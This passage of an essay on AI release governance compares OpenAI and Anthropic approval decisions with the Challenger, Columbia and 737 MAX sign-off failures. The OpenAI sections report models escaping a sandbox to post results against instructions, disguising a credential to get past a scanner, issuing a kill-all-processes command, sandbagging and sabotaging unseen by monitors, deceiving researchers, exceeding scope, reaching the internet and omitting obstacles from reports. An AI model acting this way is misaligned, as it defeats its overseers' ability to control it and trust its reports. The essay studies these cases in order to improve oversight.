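The review can also come late. Reports can be six months apart, and each covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model the day after that date, about seven months could pass before Anthropic publishes a review of the decision, unless the model is risky enough to need a separate analysis.

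Triggers work only if somebody notices the event. *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* (UA.News, summarising Live Science) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to several Australian government systems on June 18, 2026, while researching health spending. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for reporting it almost three months later. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face breach, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (ANI) reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. An approval that reopens only after a reported incident would not have been reopened for any of these that the company had not yet found, so an end date is a useful backstop.

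### Channels for dissent

A signatory can record a doubt, but most employees don't attend the sign-off meeting. They need another way to challenge a decision, particularly if their own manager made it.

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document the findings and protect the person from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

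The company has also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause must remain free to disclose that the clause exists. These terms became a public issue in 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

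California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

Anthropic's channel is for reporting breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the company followed every step and still reached the wrong answer has no breach to report, though that objection may be more important. Staff can still raise it in comments on a draft Risk Report.

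Anonymity also offers less protection when few people have read the evidence. Only three people at Pellworth have seen the transcripts, so an anonymous complaint that describes them would narrow the possible authors to those three. And if the evidence is classified or restricted by contract, the person who receives the complaint may not be allowed to hear it. For each kind of restricted evidence, Pellworth should therefore name at least one person to receive complaints who has permission to read the evidence and doesn't manage the team that holds it.

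Little is publicly known about how often staff use such channels. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to publish the number of reports or to notify the public, even when an investigation substantiates a serious report. A year with no reports could mean that staff were satisfied or that they were afraid to report.

Public posts are an unreliable substitute. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety described the past few months as "hell" for the company's safety teams, and had missed his sister's wedding because of the work. OpenAI confirmed that he worked there. His post was about workload, not opposition to a decision, so it isn't evidence about whether people can object. But it suggests that the staff who would have to notice a finding that voids a decision may be very tired.

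### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Companies don't publish anything like Pellworth's record, but outsiders can reconstruct parts of several decisions.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft of the model's weights and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. It said in its announcement that it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model, and called the step precautionary and provisional.

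Pellworth's trial has the same form. If signatories assume that a model has a dangerous ability, they don't have to wait for a test that may never be conclusive, but they need much better evidence that the safeguards work.

"Provisional" suggested that Anthropic might later drop the safeguards if further tests were reassuring. Anthropic has since made a standing commitment, in its current policy, to maintain or improve them. The safeguards include automated filters, controls on which trusted users are exempt, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards.

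### A model withdrawn from internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI approved the model for limited internal use, withdrew it and then brought it back.

The model's persistence caused problems that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

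OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, since each step could look harmless on its own. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

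It is sensible to use the original failures as the test for return, because this ties the new approval to the reason for the withdrawal. But the model doesn't always repeat an action in a replay, so a replay without failures may be partly due to chance. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. Pellworth would do better to rate both what the model tried to do and what happened.

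### GPT-6 Astra, from August to September 2026

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news first, adding that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

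On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

Press and company accounts differ on the reason. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that OpenAI always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible cyber ability, and on September 1 it called Astra its most aligned model to date. Altman's remark would also fit a well-behaved model that had become very capable, so it only weakly supports Axios' reading.

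By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence of Astra's ability. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra was at the Critical level.

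In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests with requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it published the announcement. Two days later it reported further rounds of automated attacks and released the model. A dated record would show whether the signatories waited for the last results.

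Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it had a commercial interest in widening that group.

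OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. This finding bears on the rest of the overview's evidence. OpenAI was relying on this kind of monitoring as a second layer of protection. It replied that the results came mainly from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is a reasonable reply about how the model is inclined to behave, but signatories would still need to know how much of the case for release would hold if the monitors missed something.

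OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some evidence from outside the company. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's alignment, and the institute also examined how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September, newspapers reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the model more mildly, as falling short on staying within scope and on reporting its work. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a false report to a user is a communication failure and may also be a deception. These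 accounts give no test scores that would show how serious the behaviour was.

OpenAI was also deciding when to resume training its most capable models. It had paused after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, but ANI describes an 11-day pause that ended on October 1, which puts its start at September 20. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents discovered weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited internet access.

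OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on the new condition that its frontier models have no internet access during training. It announced this on October 23, three weeks after the restart. The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had disclosed that they found several more vulnerabilities. The press accounts don't make clear whether OpenAI knew of those before it restarted.

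On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra carried out attacks in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The outside firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model solved the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber help, which somewhat hinders legitimate security research.

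GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. The safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors in some tests. The blogger argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

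OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, then seven weeks later released another model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar respect. The decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse than the released model and had also failed to stay within scope. OpenAI may instead have relaxed its standard. Outsiders could tell which if they had both models' scores and a limit that OpenAI had set before testing either one.

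| Decision | Whose evidence | Who decided | What the public accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, with outside specialists | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy then in force | Whether anyone inside objected |
| Return of the long-horizon model | OpenAI's own staff | Not named | How many situations OpenAI replayed |
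| Release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute | Not named; OpenAI's framework assigns it to the chief executive or a designated person | Whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal tests | Not named | The scores, and the limit the model missed |
| Restart of training in October | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses | Not named | Whether the outside findings came before the restart |
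| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, Irregular | Not named | How it compares with GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction over the same months. Axios reported that in August the company insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By November, it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

### Responsibility among many hands

OpenAI's announcements mostly use "we" for whoever made a decision. That is normal for a company, but it doesn't help much in working out who was at fault if the decision turns out badly.

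When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He criticised two common answers. One assigns all the responsibility to the person at the top, who may have had little control over the error. Leaders can also "take full responsibility" as a ritual, with no consequences for anyone. The other assigns responsibility to the group as a whole, which makes it hard to distinguish the people who caused the harm from those who tried to prevent it.

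Thompson instead defended personal responsibility, the view that people answer for what they contributed, by acting or failing to act, unless they have a good excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance isn't a good excuse if the person should have known better. This can apply even to a particular mistake they couldn't have foreseen, if they should have expected mistakes of that kind.

Suppose Pellworth had released the model to everyone on the strength of the biology score, and an expert had used it to design a weapon. The chief executive would be responsible for relying on a procedure with an obvious gap, even though nobody had mentioned the transcripts. The executive knew, or should have known, that the secrecy rules stopped the teams from comparing files and that such rules tend to hide conflicts. Thompson later argued for assigning responsibility for an organisation's design in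 advance, so that someone has a duty to look for such gaps before they cause harm.

The teams would be responsible for narrower failures. The head of capability should have asked whether the model was trying. The head of alignment would be at fault for staying silent only if they had reason to think the transcripts mattered to someone else. If neither head had such a reason, blaming them would be unfair and would leave the procedure unchanged.

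Sometimes the individuals' faults don't fully account for the harm. Philip Pettit argues that a group can be responsible for something for which no member is fully responsible, using the case of the three workers who oppose a plan that their own votes approve. At Pellworth, the company would have to compensate the victims and repair its procedure, whatever blame the heads deserved. The company's responsibility should come on top of individual responsibility, because a company can pay a fine without any of its employees behaving differently next time.

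A good record changes what people can plausibly claim afterwards. Everyone who signed off on Pellworth's trial signed a page stating that only the security team has read the penetration-test report, so none of them can later say they assumed someone independent had checked it. The record can also protect people. If a filter lets something through and staff take a week to notice, the head of capability can show that they warned about the workload, although this doesn't clear them completely because they still voted for 30 customers.

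People who know this may write to protect themselves. A head could attach a vague doubt to every approval in order to claim to have been right whatever happens, and a company that fears lawsuits might prefer to have no doubts in writing. Pellworth can deal with the first problem by accepting a doubt only if the head names the sub-claim in question and a finding that would settle it. The second problem is harder, but the board's safety committee could block any release that lacks the heads' written verdicts, so that leaving them out would delay the launch.

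## Failed sign-offs in spaceflight and aviation

Outsiders who study an AI release usually have only the company's announcement and perhaps a redacted report. After a fatal accident in spaceflight or aviation, official investigators can often read the internal files, question those involved and work out who knew what when the organisation gave its approval. Such investigations of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX all found that somebody had evidence of the danger before people died.

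### Challenger and its seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem with the booster joint to a 1977 test in which pressure opened the joint slightly instead of closing it. Marshall engineers objected to the design in two strongly worded memos, which Thiokol apparently never received. In 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second O-ring wasn't a reliable backup. Most of the paperwork on the problem continued to list the joint as having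 a backup, as did a Marshall tracking system five weeks after the accident.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981. In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and returned with damage in both boosters. Thiokol then tested how well a ring stayed in contact with metal surfaces as they moved apart. At 100°F, it stayed in contact. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

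Senior officials heard little of this. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing for Marshall's shuttle office warned that cold made leaks more likely. By the top-level review later that month, the briefing had become a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

### The night before the launch

On the evening before Challenger's launch, with a forecast of 26°F (−3°C), 34 people from Thiokol and Marshall joined a telephone conference. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F because nobody had flight experience below that temperature.

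George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule at the last minute, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, that Thiokol would recommend launching. A Marshall manager asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

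Hardy's promise had in effect given Thiokol a veto, but criticism from Marshall made the veto hard to use. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that they would fail. It couldn't, because it had no data from a launch that cold.

About half an hour after the recommendation, Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about rough seas that might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He didn't mention the O-rings, which he considered an issue for his own level and one the teams had resolved. The next morning, Marshall's director learned that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all told the Commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection. The launch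 director said he would not have launched if he had had the temperature information.

The clearest failure was in reporting. The final recommendation went up the chain without the objection, so the contractor appeared unanimous to the people with the authority to stop the launch. Pellworth's chief executive would be in the same position if they received only the committee's final vote. The dissent entry in Pellworth's record and the heads' written verdicts are meant to prevent this.

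Vague wording weakened a second warning that morning. Ice had formed on the launch tower, and the head of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. His staff told NASA they could not assure that it was safe. NASA's managers didn't take this as a no, and the Commission agreed that it was ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange shows why a signatory should have to answer yes or no before adding an explanation.

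### The flights nobody counted

Even if the objection had reached Aldrich, it would have lacked its strongest evidence. The managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so damage seemed to have little to do with cold. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
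|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The first column alone suggests that damage was about as common on warm days as on cold ones. With both columns, the rate is four out of four on cold days and three out of 20 on warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

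That figure somewhat overstates the case, because it uses a dividing line chosen after the fact. The table also can't show how the seals would behave far below 53°F, but that uncertainty was itself a reason to wait. The Commission estimated that the joint that failed was at about 28°F, 25 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

Mulloy's 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 8% (0.9²⁴). The record alone therefore couldn't rule out a 10% risk per flight, even for launches in normal weather.

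Unlike the groups in hidden-profile experiments, Thiokol and Marshall both had the flight records, but nobody had made the comparison. Marshall's director of quality assurance said afterwards that the pattern "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data. His staff should have looked for such trends, but he reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference.

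### Broken rules or gradual acceptance

The Commission put much of the blame on managers who kept problems to themselves. After a flight in April 1985 on which one primary seal failed completely, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until the problem was resolved. He could waive it on his own, and did so for each flight that followed. NASA's rules required him to report constraints to the programme's senior managers, but they didn't know about this one. Five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed, apparently by mistake, so the constraint didn't come up in the final reviews.

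In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that each time the seals were damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found a reason to accept it, and treated the new level as normal. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers weren't knowingly breaking rules or gambling with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. By 1986, engineers and managers also expected anyone who challenged an accepted risk to bring numbers. When Marshall asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern that night, he said he couldn't.

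Much of the Commission's evidence fits Vaughan's account. Thiokol had called the damage "not desirable but ... acceptable", and Mulloy testified that no rule required him to tell Aldrich about the conference. Marshall and Thiokol also raised the pressure of a leak test that they knew could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings. As the pressure increased, the share of flights with damage in one type of joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. The unreported launch constraint fits her account less well, because a written rule covered it.

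The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986 and placed less weight on communication than the Commission had. It thought the main failure was years of poor technical decisions by people who knew enough to act. Senior officials at NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the seals in August 1985. The briefing described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

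These explanations call for different remedies, and the evidence supports adopting both. If the main problem was communication, Pellworth needs a way for an objection to reach the last signatory unchanged. If Vaughan is right, that may not be enough, because the team that should object may have stopped seeing anything unusual. Pellworth would then also need to set limits before testing and have someone outside the team approve any change to them.

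### Columbia and the missing images

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The shuttle stayed in orbit for two weeks. When it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing, the shuttle broke up, and all seven people aboard died.

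Excerpts from the accident board's report, published by Spaceflight Now, describe three requests by NASA engineers or managers for images of the shuttle in orbit. The board also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The chair of the mission management team had a request cancelled after the US military had started to act on it. She had tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images, but hadn't asked the engineers who were analysing the strike.

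Those engineers then had to show that images were necessary, which was difficult without knowing how bad the damage was. The board noted that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal as before Challenger. One engineer wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to his managers. His team also had to rely on a computer model calibrated with debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit the shuttle.

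Secrecy was also a factor. The board found that nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's imaging systems could do, so the managers didn't know how good the images would be when they decided they weren't worth having. Someone with the right clearance could have told them whether the images would be useful without explaining how the systems worked.

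Before discussion failed during the flight, NASA had already missed a chance to reopen the question of foam. Foam had come off on most of the missions for which NASA had pictures, although the original design requirements didn't allow debris to hit the shuttle. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. NASA assigned someone to investigate but kept flying, and postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch. As with the O-rings, earlier flights that had returned safely made a known defect look harmless.

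### NASA's two attempts at independent safety

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office and had its head report directly to the Administrator.

After Columbia was lost, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety culture "straining to hold together" what remained of a once strong programme, where it had expected a vigorous safety organisation. The reform had given the new safety office access to the Administrator but no control over safety budgets. The office had also never gained direct authority over safety staff across NASA, many of whom depended for funding on the programmes they checked. Safety staff attended meetings about the foam but didn't press the engineers' concerns.

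The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Under this arrangement, a manager like Mulloy couldn't have waived his own launch constraint.

NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists outside the programmes' chain of command. It later replaced this system with one that gives engineering and safety staff at each centre their own route for taking a disagreement above the programme's managers. The board's argument also applies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose independence depends partly on who appoints them and who can remove them.

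Two other recommendations dealt more directly with what had gone wrong during the flight. Route Fifty's *Crash probe panel urges in-flight shuttle imagery* (2003) reports that the board wanted images of the shuttle in orbit to be a standard requirement for every flight, so that engineers would no longer have to justify asking for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) also include training the mission management team on simulated emergencies that involve many unknowns and require it to work with people from other organisations. A release committee could rehearse in the same way with an invented case in which one team's restricted file undermines another team's result.

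### The 737 MAX and a system that grew

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, and on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

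Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and allowed it to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing didn't send the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a revised safety assessment that covered the change.

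Some people at both organisations knew about the expanded system, but some of those who had to approve things that depended on it did not. In 2020, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation described this split within the FAA.

| Group | What it knew before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers and test pilots | MCAS now worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser much further. |
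| Boeing's technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA on training | Some learned of the change only after asking the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. |
| FAA flight-test staff | They knew of the change. |
| Key FAA certification engineers | They didn't know of the change. |
| FAA staff who set pilot training | They didn't know of the change. |
| Airline pilots | Most had never heard of MCAS. |

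Poor coordination was only part of the problem. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

Dividing the work also meant that nobody properly checked whether pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within seconds. Boeing's safety assessment relied on them doing so, but the manual and the training didn't tell them that the system existed. Each decision might have seemed reasonable to someone who didn't know about the other. The faulty sensor also set off several other warnings at once, which made the cause harder to recognise.

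The FAA asked an international panel to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) concluded that Boeing hadn't evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA was too little involved and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who carried out certification work on the FAA's behalf. Like NASA's safety staff, these employees worked for the organization whose product they checked.

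The sign-off failed at the step where the safety claim was divided. Several groups approved their own parts of the aircraft, and nobody reassessed the whole after one part changed. The redesign was visible, so a rule that any significant increase in MCAS's power voided earlier approvals would have sent the new version back to every group that had relied on the old one. Pellworth's record includes a similar rule for its trial, listing retraining and filter changes as findings that void the approval.

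The FAA partly reopened its decision nine days after the first crash, when it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the stabiliser moved unexpectedly, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In an analysis a few weeks later, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It still relied on the directive while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came four months after the directive was issued.

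The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. The new software compares readings from two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far. In 2020, Congress also passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems, including later changes, and forbids them to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA.

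### How far the comparison holds

NASA and Boeing worked with much more settled standards than AI developers, who still write most of their own thresholds. NASA had categories for parts whose failure could kill a crew, and the FAA has detailed rules for certifying aircraft. But these standards gave less protection than one might expect. Mulloy argued that Thiokol had no basis for stopping the launch because there was no temperature rule for the joint. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA's certification requirements hadn't kept up with increasingly complex aircraft. AI developers would benefit from common standards, but they would still need to listen to someone who describes a danger the standards don't cover.

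Engineers in these industries also had better evidence from failures than AI developers have. Airlines have decades of records, and NASA could recover its boosters after each flight and measure seal damage to a thousandth of an inch. An AI developer may never learn that somebody almost succeeded in misusing its model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and hold back, which a rubber seal cannot do. A developer that copied NASA's best methods could therefore still be badly misled by its test results.

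The largest difference between these cases and Pellworth is secrecy. No law stopped Mulloy from telling Aldrich about the O-rings, and the FAA's flight-test staff were free to tell their colleagues about MCAS. These organisations failed to combine their evidence even though they were mostly allowed to, which suggests that relaxing Pellworth's secrecy rules wouldn't solve its problem by itself. Apart from the clearance problem during Columbia's flight, the cases provide little evidence of how much harm secrecy adds.

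Investigators had powers that few outside evaluators of AI have. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought its original charter gave it too little independence, so it arranged its own staff, budget and records. It published nearly everything significant but kept some statements confidential so that witnesses could speak freely. An investigation of an AI accident could work the same way, although it would also need staff with clearance to read hazardous or classified files.

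All three cases are approvals that ended in disaster. Engineers probably raised objections before many launches that went well, but nobody has investigated those launches as thoroughly. The cases therefore can't show how often a warning like Boisjoly's turns out to be right, or how many safe flights a stricter rule would have delayed. They also make the decisive evidence look more obvious than it was, because investigators started reading the files already knowing which of thousands of components had failed.
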